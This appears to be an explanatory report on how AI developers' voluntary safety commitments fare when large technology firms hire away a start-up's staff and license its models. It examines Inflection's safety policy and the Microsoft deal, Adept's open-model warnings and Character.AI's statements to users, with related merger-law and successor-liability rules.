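# What happens to AI safety commitments when large technology firms hire away a start-up's staff

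## Safety promises and deals that take the staff but leave the company

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure or restrict its systems. Many developers began making such promises in 2023, first to governments and then in their own policies. A year later, some of the largest technology firms began to take over AI start-ups by hiring the founders and many of the researchers and paying to license the technology, while leaving the company itself in place. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024, Amazon with Adept in June and Google with Character.AI in August. Goldman (2024), in *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign*, described the method as the large firms' new blueprint.

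In a hire-and-license deal, one firm (the hiring company) hires a start-up's staff and takes a licence from it, and the start-up (the remaining company) carries on without them. Lawyers and journalists also call this a reverse acqui-hire, a quasi-merger or a "pracquisition", among other names. If the remaining company had made safety promises, which of the two firms, if either, must now keep them depends on the kind of promise and on what changed hands.

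### Who can enforce a safety promise

In July 2023 seven companies, including Inflection, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, made eight promises to the US government on safety, security and trust, known as the White House commitments. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models internally and externally for a range of risks and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) calls the commitments voluntary. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), found no enforcement terms in the announcement. It also noted that where a promise mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments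 to the White House?* (2025) says a key design flaw is the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the promises or telling the public about them.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are also voluntary. Their text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories and calls for each to publish a safety framework. A safety framework states which severe risks a developer tests for, which levels of risk it considers intolerable, and what it will do before a model reaches those levels.

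A safety framework is another kind of promise, a policy that a company publishes about itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses that developers revise these commitments unilaterally and that no institution can compel them to delay or withdraw a model. California's SB 53 limits that freedom a little by holding companies to their published commitments. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

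Published policies also create other legal risks. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns that a company may face claims under securities, fraud or consumer law if its safety documents differ from what it tells investors or customers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because US courts judge negligence by what reasonable practice would have been. But a negligence claim requires an injured person, so a company that skips a promised test and harms nobody faces little risk of one.

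Promises that a company makes to users about a product, in its terms of service, its privacy policy or a page for parents, have the clearest enforcer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. According to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, a draft statement the agency published in July 2026 confirms that AI products are not exempt. Deception here means a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

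Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argued in 2023 that the FTC could use the same power against a company that breaks a pledge to the White House, and that states could do likewise under their own consumer laws. Senior officials of each company had affirmed the pledges in public, and several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had also brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for transferring European data. The argument is sound in principle, but it is harder to make about a pledge than about a product page, because many of the pledges speak only of "developing" or "prioritizing" something. Kelley Drye also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to test the theory.

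### Three ways to take over a start-up

The table compares a hire-and-license deal with the two older ways of taking over a start-up.

| | Ordinary acquisition | Classic acqui-hire | Hire-and-license deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Buyer takes control | Buyer takes control | Existing owners keep control; the hiring company buys no shares or a minority |
| Staff | Mostly stay, under a new owner | Engineers join the buyer and are the reason for the deal | Founders and key researchers change employer; the others stay |
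| Technology | Comes with the company | Comes with the company, though the buyer may shelve it | Start-up keeps ownership; the hiring company gets a licence |
| Debts and duties | Stay in the company, which the buyer now controls | Stay in the company, which the buyer now controls | Stay in the company, which the hiring company does not control |
| Investors | Sell their shares | Sell their shares | Keep their shares and receive part of the licence fee |
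| US pre-merger filing | Required if the deal is large enough | Required if the deal is large enough | Normally none |

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer agrees a price with the start-up's board, notifies the authorities if the deal is large, waits, and then takes the shares. The start-up usually becomes a subsidiary and keeps its contracts, debts and promises, and the new owner decides whether it honours them. US regulators have said that such a sale does not cancel promises to users. When Facebook was about to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, FTC staff wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's users could continue to rely on its privacy promises. If the promises were broken after the sale, both companies could be violating Section 5. IAPP's *Keeping Promises* quotes the agency saying the same about mergers in general.

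In a classic acqui-hire, the buyer purchases the whole company to get its engineers. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) draws on research by the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky to explain why firms in the 2010s did this instead of simply offering the engineers jobs. Founders gained more prestige from selling a company than from quitting it, and they wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. The engineers also had a tax advantage, because money they received for their shares counted as capital gains rather than pay. The buyer often had no use for the product and, as *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (Kazimirov, 2025) observes, could shelve it and move the engineers to other work. A promise about a product can therefore be left with nothing to apply to, even when the buyer purchases the whole company.

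In a hire-and-license deal, a company offers jobs to a start-up's best technical people while the start-up's board grants it a licence to the technology, without the company buying the start-up. The licence fee goes to the start-up, which can pass money on to its investors. According to Hutchinson, most of the gain goes to the founders and engineers who move, through their new pay packages. Investors and the remaining employees generally get far less than they would from a full sale.

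Large firms that mainly want a start-up's staff also pay to license its technology, and Hutchinson argues that they do so to avoid lawsuits. When founders leave, investors could accuse them and the board of breaching their fiduciary duties, meaning their obligation to act in the interests of the company and its owners. A large fee lets the board present the deal as a genuine sale of technology rights. The Inflection deal fits this reading, since about $620 million of the roughly $650 million was licence fee and the rest paid for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. So does a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Hutchinson, that people working on AI at Google did not know what the company would do with Character.AI's technology. Kazimirov argues that the licence stops the start-up from coming back as a competitor with technology that the large firm lacks. This explanation fits exclusive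 licences best. Many of these licences are non-exclusive, so the start-up may sell the same technology to others, though it may find few buyers without its engineers.

### Why these deals normally need no pre-merger filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) requires the parties to certain large mergers and acquisitions to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and to wait before closing. FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the lowest deal-size threshold at $133.9 million. Several hire-and-license deals have cost many times that, although Kazimirov suggests that such transactions fall below the thresholds. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that the FTC office that runs the system has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the HSR rules, and the Act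 does not cover hiring. A deal made up only of such a licence and hiring therefore requires no filing, whatever its price. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence from the chip start-up Groq and hired its founder and core engineers, all without a filing.

Under Rule 801.90, an anti-avoidance rule, the authorities must disregard any device whose purpose is to escape the Act and look at the substance of the deal. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers hire-and-license deals. After a 2019 case in which Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million, FTC staff proposed asking whether the benefit that motivated a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Hire-and-license deals look exposed under that test, because speed is, according to Hutchinson, one of their main attractions, and much of it comes from skipping the review.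 HSF Kramer considers the test too crude. The cases the government brought involved using an agent to hold shares or splitting a reportable purchase into steps, and a licence combined with job offers does neither. The firm allows for an exception if the start-up dissolves after granting the licence, because a licence that is non-exclusive in name may then be exclusive in fact. This gives both sides a reason to keep the remaining company alive.

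US antitrust authorities have not settled how to treat these deals. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports that the FTC chairman said in January 2026 that the agency was looking closely at them and might issue guidance. In September Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to skirt antitrust scrutiny in its deal with Groq. A fine is possible, but The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* indicates that investigators are unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal.

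Merger review is about competition, and officials reading an HSR filing would not check safety promises. The waiting period still matters for those promises because it means regulators learn of a deal before it closes. FTC staff sent the WhatsApp letter while that purchase was pending. A hire-and-license deal has no such mandatory waiting period.

### Why the promise stays with the company

A company is a legal person separate from its staff, so a promise it makes binds the company rather than its employees. When a researcher who ran a start-up's safety tests moves to another company, the researcher's skills go too, but the duty to run the tests stays with the start-up. The hiring company never made the promise and does not control the start-up. The start-up is still bound by its promise, but may no longer employ anyone who knows how to carry it out.

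The law sometimes makes a buyer answer for a seller's obligations, under rules known as successor liability. The leading Californian statement is the Supreme Court of California's *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), and the California Court of Appeal (2019) has since repeated it. A company that buys another's principal assets does not take on its liabilities, unless one of four exceptions applies:

- the buyer agreed to take them on, expressly or by implication;
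- the deal amounts to a merger of the two companies (a "de facto merger");
- the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller;
- the seller transferred the assets in order to escape its debts by fraud.

The case shows how narrow these exceptions are. A man fell from a ladder made by a company that had since sold its business and dissolved. The buyer had kept the factory, workers, designs and brand name, and customers saw no sign of a new owner. Yet the court found that none of the four exceptions applied. The buyer had paid adequate cash, so there was no merger in substance. It would have counted as a mere continuation of the seller only if it had paid too little to meet the claims of the seller's creditors, or if the two companies had shared officers, directors or stockholders. The injured man won his appeal only because the court made a special exception for defective products, partly on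 the ground that the sale and dissolution had left him nobody else to sue.

A hire-and-license deal is even further from successor liability than the ladder company was, because the hiring company has not bought the start-up's principal assets. It has licensed some of them, usually for a large sum in cash. A claimant might have a stronger case where a founder takes a post at the hiring company and keeps a board seat or shares in the start-up. The risk to the hiring company may also grow if the start-up runs out of money, since buyers are more exposed when a seller has dissolved or cannot meet its liabilities, according to Taft's *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements*. (Sales in bankruptcy follow different rules.) But the doctrine mostly decides who pays a debt or compensates an injury. A promise to test future models creates no debt, and it is hard to see who could sue over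 it.

### Four things that can happen to a promise

In an invented example, an AI firm with 70 staff has promised on its website to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. A large technology firm hires 60 of them, including everyone who ran the tests, and pays for a non-exclusive licence to the models. The original company still has ten staff, and the promise is still on its website.

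The promise counts as passed on if the hiring company says it will take the promise over, or if a law or a court requires it to. Here the large firm might announce that it will test every model the 60 newcomers build, as their old employer had promised.

More likely, the new staff will work under the large firm's existing rules, which replace the start-up's promise and may be stricter or weaker. For instance, a safety framework that requires full testing only above a certain level of capability would exempt from it some models that the start-up had promised to test. Finding out whether the promise or the rules protect the public better requires comparing the two texts.

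A promise lapses when its maker withdraws it or when it no longer applies to anything. The ten people left might take down the web page or close the company. They might also stop building models and sell services that run on someone else's. This would not break a promise to test every new model, because they would have no new models to test. The White House promises that cover only models beyond the 2023 frontier can lapse in the same way, without any announcement, once a signatory stops competing at that level.

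Finally, the promise may still apply, but nobody outside the company establishes whether it is kept. Suppose the ten release a new model a year later and publish nothing about testing. They may have tested it with hired help, or not at all. The loss of the testing team is a reason to ask, but the lack of published results does not prove a breach, so the promise counts as unchecked. The promise can be unchecked at the start-up and replaced at the large firm at the same time, since the 60 and the ten now build different models for different employers.

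## What Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had promised before their deals, 2022 to early 2024

Inflection AI made far more safety promises before its deal than Adept or Character.AI did. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection with the investor Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. In 2023 the company released Pi, a chatbot meant to be a supportive personal assistant. The same year it signed the White House commitments, wrote a safety policy at the British government's request and endorsed an international code of conduct. Adept was building AI agents to operate computers for people, and Character.AI let users chat with real or fictional characters. Neither company is listed as a signatory of the main government pledges of the period.

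### What the White House commitments covered

The Biden administration announced the commitments on 21 July 2023. A scope clause limits five of the eight commitments, those about particular models, to models beyond the "current industry frontier". The White House text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

| Promise | What it involves | Only models beyond the frontier? |
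|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Tests by staff and outside experts for help with weapons and cyberattacks, misuse of tools, self-copying and bias | Yes |
| Sharing information | Setting up or joining a forum to exchange standards and findings on dangerous capabilities | No |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Limiting access to unreleased weights and watching for insider threats | Yes |
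| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes for people who find unsafe behaviour | Yes |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | Watermarks or records of origin, and a tool for checking them | Yes |
| Public reporting | A report with each significant release on safety tests, limitations and societal risks | Yes |
| Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy and the protection of children | No |
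| AI for major social problems | Support for work on climate change, cancer and cyber threats | No |

The five restricted promises are also the most concrete, since a company can show that it tested a model or opened a bounty.

None of the models that Inflection released before its deal seems to have exceeded the "current" frontier in the clause. *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, a 2023 forum post by an outside observer, put the benchmark results of the company's first model, Inflection-1, close to those of GPT-3.5. In March 2024, the month of the Microsoft deal, Inflection released Inflection-2.5 and claimed that it "approaches GPT-4's performance" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *8th March 2024*). By the company's own account, then, its newest model was still slightly weaker than GPT-4, which the clause lists. "Current" could mean the frontier as of July 2023 or one that moves as better models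 appear, but Inflection-2.5 fell short of both.

The restricted promises might have applied later. According to the same forum post, Suleyman's remarks suggested that Inflection planned models 10 or 100 times the size of GPT-4 within 18 months, though he may have meant the whole field.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien point out that the commitments do not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, even one within scope. As worded, they would allow a company to find a dangerous capability, report it and release the model anyway. Ee and O'Brien also note that the promise to mark AI-made material covers sound and images but apparently not text. The promise also exempts the default voices of AI assistants, so it had little bearing on a conversational product like Pi.

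Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Inflection was not a founding member. Its absence did not break the promise to share information, which allowed other mechanisms, and Ee and O'Brien thought the absent companies could still share findings more informally.

On the day of the announcement, Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* found no metrics for judging the promises, and the White House could not say when companies would report their progress or when outsiders would check it. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments include no provision for a signatory that changes owner, stops building large models or loses most of its staff.

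Inflection's own announcement, *The precautionary principle* (Inflection AI, 2023), published the same day, went further than the pledge. The company summed up the first promise as "Challenge and red-team everything" and did not mention the frontier limit. It said that its safety team continuously tested its models and worked with outside experts, that it kept a public list of its product's known limitations, and that a safety paper was forthcoming. It also urged lawmakers to ban chatbots from electioneering, but made no promise about how Pi would behave during elections.

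### Inflection's safety policy, area by area

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out their policies in nine areas of safety. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to seven companies' replies. Six companies published theirs on 27 October, the same day as the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) followed on 30 October. The policy uses the term "frontier AI" without defining it and often refers just to Inflection's own models, so it covered systems that the White House scope clause left out.

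In Area 1, on responsible capability scaling, Inflection described a plan to enlarge its models in phases and check their safety at each one. Frontier models had to pass evaluations and outside red-teaming before public launch. But the company gave no level of capability or risk at which it would stop, which makes the policy looser than the safety frameworks the 2024 Seoul commitments called for.

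The strongest promise is in Area 2, on evaluations and red-teaming. A dedicated safety team would review each candidate model, and a model that failed the company's internal standards could not launch. Inflection described the team as "not beholden to a product or technical team" and free to delay a launch or scrap a feature. The standards covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content, among other things, but the policy does not give the thresholds for passing. Mental health professionals had already helped test how the models handled difficult conversations, and the models had been separately examined for biosecurity risks. Inflection said it was expanding its teams to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

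In Area 3, on training data, Inflection said that its legal team and chief executive, then Suleyman, reviewed all the data together. In Area 4, on security, it mentioned restricted access to data and code as well as technical safeguards. The company declined to list all of its measures but called them competitive with the best in the field, a claim outsiders could not test.

Area 5 deals with misuse after launch. The safety team monitored the platform around the clock, and automatic "tripwires" alerted on-call staff to unusual behaviour such as systematic attempts to defeat the safeguards. The staff could then block the users responsible. Inflection was also experimenting with using language models to detect misuse.

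The promises in areas 6 and 7 are the easiest to check. Inflection already had a public safety page that listed known problems with its models, and it said it reviewed and updated the page periodically. It next planned to publish a technical safety paper, following a June 2023 memo on Inflection-1's benchmark scores. It was also setting up a process to publish safety documentation with each new model. Since July it had run a closed bug bounty pilot, in which invited researchers reported security flaws and ways of manipulating the models, and it intended to open the scheme more widely to the public before the end of the year.

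Area 8 concerns research on the risks of AI. Inflection believed that personal AIs could be people's companions for years or even decades, and acknowledged that doing this well required using psychology and sociology to understand the risks. It was still building its research team for this and promised to release work "as we enter 2024". Its product, Pi, had already been available for about six months when it made this promise. The company also campaigned for an international panel on AI safety, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

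In Area 9, on identifying AI-generated material, Inflection reported talks with other companies about common standards and support for work on child safety. It did not promise to mark anything its own models produced.

Nine promises in the policy are specific enough to test, at least in principle:

| No. | Promise | When | What could show that Inflection kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safety team independent of product teams reviews models and can block a launch | Ongoing | Accounts from team members, or a launch the team delayed |
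| 2 | Outside experts red-team models before launch, with work extending to CBRN risks | Ongoing, with CBRN work "now underway" | Published results, or confirmation from the testers |
| 3 | The safety team monitors misuse around the clock | Ongoing | Reports on misuse, or staff accounts |
| 4 | The bug bounty opens more widely to the public | By the end of 2023 | A public page with rules for taking part |
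| 5 | Inflection publishes a technical safety paper | No date | The paper |
| 6 | Safety documentation accompanies each new model | At each release | A model card or similar document |
| 7 | Inflection publishes research on the psychological and social effects of personal AI | "As we enter 2024" | The research |
| 8 | A public page lists known limitations, with periodic updates | Ongoing | The page and archived copies of it |
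| 9 | The legal team and the chief executive review all training data | Ongoing | Internal records |

Anyone with a web browser can check promises 4 to 8. The others concern work inside the company, which outsiders cannot easily see.

The wording also affects what would count as a breach. Inflection "intended" to open the bounty and was "implementing a process" for safety documentation, so if either never happened, a plan would have failed. It described the safety team and the monitoring as already in place. If the team left and nobody replaced it while the policy stayed online, those statements would become false, which would probably give a consumer regulator a better case than an abandoned plan would.

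Inflection backed two international initiatives in the same week. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* lists the code's eleven actions and states the company's support for all of them. The actions overlap heavily with the White House promises but apply to "advanced AI systems" in general, with no threshold limiting them to frontier models. On 2 November, at Bletchley, Inflection was among the companies that recognised the importance of working with governments to test the next generation of models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records that session, is a chair's statement of what participants agreed, which is weaker than a pledge signed by each company.

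### Who did the safety work at Inflection

Several of these promises depended on Inflection's safety team, about which the company published little. The policy describes a dedicated in-house team with on-call experts but names no members and gives no headcount. The company's job advertisement for a safety engineer gives more detail about the work, which would include building safety evaluations, creating tools for monitoring and reporting unsafe behaviour by users, curating data, and training models to follow its safety policies. One person might therefore contribute to promises 1, 2 and 3.

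The only estimate of the team's size comes from an outsider. *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of about 40 employees in 2023, found nobody clearly listed as working on AI safety at the company, and guessed that fewer than five people did so. This is weak evidence, as the piece acknowledged, because safety staff may have called themselves "technical staff" or had no profile. The company may also have hired more people before it published the policy in October.

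If the guess was roughly right, the team had few people to spare. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, not counting the work of testing models. Automatic alerts and on-call shifts would reduce that number, but losing a few people could still have left Inflection unable to keep its promise of constant monitoring.

### What its status as a public benefit corporation required

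Inflection was a public benefit corporation (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023; Fortune, 2023), a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public benefit as well as returns for its owners. *An Inflection point*, the founders' announcement of Pi, explained the choice and said the company had to balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its activities, and its specific public purpose. That purpose was to develop products that "harness the power of AI to improve human well-being and productivity", while respecting individual freedoms and ensuring that current and future generations benefited widely.

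Delaware, the most important US state for company law, has allowed this form since 2013, according to Cyprus Mail's *Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation* (2025). The board must balance these interests, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. This duty governs how directors make decisions and does not require any particular safety measure. Inflection's board could have weighed all three interests and still decided to cut the safety team or cancel the bug bounty. The stated purpose does not mention testing and is so broad that very different businesses could satisfy it.

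Unlike the White House pledge, the legal form placed a continuing legal duty on the company, though not on employees who left. The founders called the form "a modest step in the right direction".

### Adept's warnings on its open models

Adept's plainest statements about safety came with two models that it released for anyone to download. The first, released on 7 September 2023, was Persimmon-8B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. *Releasing Persimmon-8B* (Elsen, Odena and colleagues, 2023) called it a "raw model release" and said that Adept had added no further training or filtering to control toxic outputs. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Adept compared Persimmon with rival models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, none of which measured toxic output or help with dangerous tasks.

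Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, wrote that Adept's approach to safety was "to skip it entirely and clearly announce this". Clark co-founded Anthropic, a rival developer, but the description matches Adept's own. In Adept's defence, the model was small, and developers who read the announcement knew what was missing. That defence is weaker for the version Adept had trained for conversation, because people could use it as a chatbot straight away. Adept's model card for that version, *persimmon-8b-chat*, explains how to format a question and contains no safety warning.

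Adept gave fuller warnings with Fuyu-8B, a model that accepts images and text, which it released on 17 October 2023. Adept described it as a small version of the model behind its own product. The *Fuyu-8B Model Card* limits the model to research, and the licence forbids commercial use. In the card, Adept again says that it had added no controls on undesirable outputs, and that developers should expect to train the model further for their own purposes. Adept also rules out using the model to generate factual accounts of people or events, and warns that such models can reinforce social biases. The suggested research uses include computer control, where a model's mistakes can turn into actions. The warnings concern the downloadable version, so they do not show which safeguards Adept had built into its commercial product.

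In January 2024 Adept announced a larger model, Fuyu-Heavy, designed for agents. Adept called it the strongest model of its kind trained outside Google or OpenAI and rated it roughly equal to Google's Gemini Pro on standard text tests. By the time of the Amazon deal, Adept therefore had more capable technology than its open models.

Unlike Inflection's promises, the warnings on Adept's two open models did not commit the company to any future work. Adept used them to tell users what it had not done, and left that work to the users. A company hiring Adept's staff would therefore find few commitments to take over, and Adept could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

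### What Character.AI told its users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA, founded Character.AI's parent company in 2021 and launched the service in September 2022. Much of the detail about its early conduct comes from lawsuits, including the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which presents one side's allegations but also quotes interviews from before the Google deal.

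In January 2023 Shazeer compared the work to chemistry in the days of alchemy and said that the most fun part was putting something out and letting "people use it however they want". That April he was asked why Google had not released LaMDA. He said that large companies worried about products that can say anything, and that a start-up could move faster. The plan was to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". In these remarks Shazeer did not promise to test the product before release, whereas Inflection's policy was to test many times before launch.

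The state also alleges that the founders launched the service before finishing safety work that they had endorsed in a February 2022 paper on LaMDA. The paper would be evidence of what they knew about the risks, but it was research by Google staff, not a promise by Character.AI to its users. Part of the state's chronology is also doubtful. According to the complaint, Google decided against releasing LaMDA after a public controversy in June 2022, and the founders then left and immediately started their company. But the complaint also gives 2021 as the year the company was founded, so the founders could have known of Google's decision when they launched the service, but not when they started the company.

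The company presented Character.AI to the public as entertainment, a place to "connect, learn, and tell stories". On a help page, it told users that the characters were good at pretending to be real, meaning that they imitated the way humans talk. This is closer to a disclosure than a safety promise, and it might reassure some readers but mislead others. The state's lawyers consulted these statements in November 2025, more than a year after the Google deal, so earlier users may have seen different wording.

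The complaint's most relevant statement for parents is the company's claim that children's safety was a "top priority". The state contrasts this with what it calls a lack of parental controls and effective age checks in an app available through Apple's and Google's stores. The complaint's introduction quotes the phrase but gives no date for it, so it is weak evidence of a promise made before August 2024, even if it matters for the company's later conduct.

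### Government pledges without Adept or Character.AI

Neither Adept nor Character.AI was among the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, or among the eight that joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Adept attended the Bletchley summit, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations*, but the chair's statement on testing does not name it. Character.AI is not on the summit's list of companies.

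Both were also missing from the list of sixteen Seoul signatories that the UK Government announced on 21 May 2024, about a month before Adept's deal and less than three months before Character.AI's. They did not necessarily refuse to sign, since governments chose which companies to approach and concentrated on the largest developers. Amazon and Google had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, so the staff who moved to them that summer joined companies with more public safety promises than the ones they left.

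## Microsoft hires Inflection's staff, March 2024

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, along with most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Inflection had published its safety policy less than five months earlier. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Hoffman, the third founder, did not join them. Inflection appointed Sean White chief executive the same day and continued to run Pi.

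### What Microsoft paid for

Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) took the $650 million total from a person familiar with the deal, and South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* divides it into $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later examined the contracts but removed the sums from its published decision. That decision, CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes five arrangements:

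- **Job offers.** Microsoft made individual offers to Inflection's employees, and the "vast majority" accepted.
- **A licence.** Microsoft received non-exclusive rights to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
- **A waiver.** Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft for recruiting the staff.
- **A loan facility.** Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. Siegler put the renegotiated line at $140 million.
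- **Transition services.** Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection a team of its former employees for a time, to give engineering and technical support.

Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new staff could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. It already had its own assistant, Copilot, so it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users. This supports Hutchinson's view that large firms buy such licences mainly for legal protection. The licence also had some commercial use. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, it covered Inflection's newest model, Inflection-2.5, which Microsoft was to offer on its Azure cloud service.

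The two companies divided Inflection's business as follows.

| | Microsoft | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two founders and most of the staff | A new chief executive, the few who stayed and new recruits |
| Models | A licence to use them | Ownership, and the right to license them to others |
| Pi | Nothing | The service, its users and their data |
| Computing power | Access to computing clusters | Some capacity, part of which it was trying to shed |
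| Safety policy of October 2023 | Not a party to it | Still bound by it |

Inflection's investors received $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar invested. Fast Company Middle East put the expected payout at $380 million. That would have left about $270 million of Microsoft's payment before tax and other costs, so Inflection could probably afford to hire new safety staff. But it was also cutting back. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that Inflection was trying to offload computing capacity and wanted a partial refund from its cloud provider, CoreWeave, as it turned from consumers to business customers.

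### Who was left to do the safety work

The CMA's decision is the longest official account of the move, but it does not single out safety staff. It lists Inflection's workforce before the deal as software engineers, product designers and managers, recruiters and administrators. The published version omits how many people moved, most of their roles, and how many people Inflection had in July 2024, so it does not show whether the safety team's members went to Microsoft, stayed or found work elsewhere. Some employees turned Microsoft down to stay at Inflection or join other organisations. If the team had fewer than five people, as the outside estimate suggests, and its members left at the same rate as their colleagues, few or none of them would have remained.

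The deal affected some of Inflection's promises sooner than others. Pi stayed online throughout, so the promise of round-the-clock monitoring applied from the first day under the new management. The promise that a safety team would review each candidate model mattered only when Inflection next had a model to launch. Inflection had also promised that its legal team and chief executive would review all training data. Suleyman's part in that review belonged to his position rather than to him personally, so White could take it over.

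The transition agreement may have helped with monitoring. It provided for the lent staff to do what was reasonably necessary to keep something operating, but the CMA redacted what that was. If the work included watching for misuse of Pi, Microsoft employees could have kept the monitoring promise for a while. The CMA describes the agreement as covering only ad hoc engineering and technical support, so it would have been a poor substitute for independent launch reviews.

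The licence raised a separate problem, because Inflection's policy described monitoring of its own platform. When Microsoft offers Inflection-2.5 to Azure customers, the traffic runs through Microsoft's service, where Inflection's safety team would not necessarily see it. Microsoft would be responsible for detecting misuse there, under its own rules.

### Whether Microsoft took over Inflection's promises

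Microsoft said in a statement to GeekWire in June 2024 that the agreements had let it recruit people to speed up work on Copilot, while Inflection continued its "independent business". Microsoft did not say in the statement that it was taking on any of Inflection's obligations. None of the five arrangements the CMA described deals with safety promises either, although the redacted passages may contain terms that do.

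Microsoft also told the CMA that each Inflection employee had chosen individually to resign, that it had not required a minimum number to accept its job offers, and that Inflection still controlled the future of its own products. Microsoft was arguing about merger law, but a company that takes this position is unlikely to accept that it inherited the start-up's safety policy.

Successor liability would probably not change this. A claimant could point out that Hoffman sat on both companies' boards and that Microsoft had invested in Inflection in earlier funding rounds. But Inflection still owned its models and Pi, and Microsoft had paid a large sum for what it received.

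Microsoft's rules replaced Inflection's for the people who moved. These included the White House commitments, which both companies had signed on the same day. The text was identical, but its effect could differ, because it applied to models beyond the frontier described in its scope clause, and Microsoft had far more money than Inflection to build one. At first this difference mattered little, because the newcomers worked on Copilot and Microsoft was using models from its partner OpenAI, another signatory, across its products.

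In February 2025 Microsoft published the second set of rules, its Frontier Governance Framework. This was the safety framework it had promised under the Seoul commitments. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy. Microsoft first screens its most capable models for early signs of these capabilities. It tests models that show such signs more deeply and rates their risk from low to critical. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards before release. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it commits to pausing development and deployment.

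This Microsoft policy is stricter than Inflection's on severe risks, because Inflection's set no stopping point. It is narrower on everyday harms, since Microsoft handles matters such as hateful or explicit content under its general rules for responsible AI. Inflection had also promised research on AI companions, and Microsoft's rules contain no equivalent beyond the general White House promise on societal risks.

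Inflection's former staff joined Microsoft eleven months before the framework appeared. During that time, the White House commitments and Microsoft's internal rules covered their work, but no published thresholds specified when to stop it.

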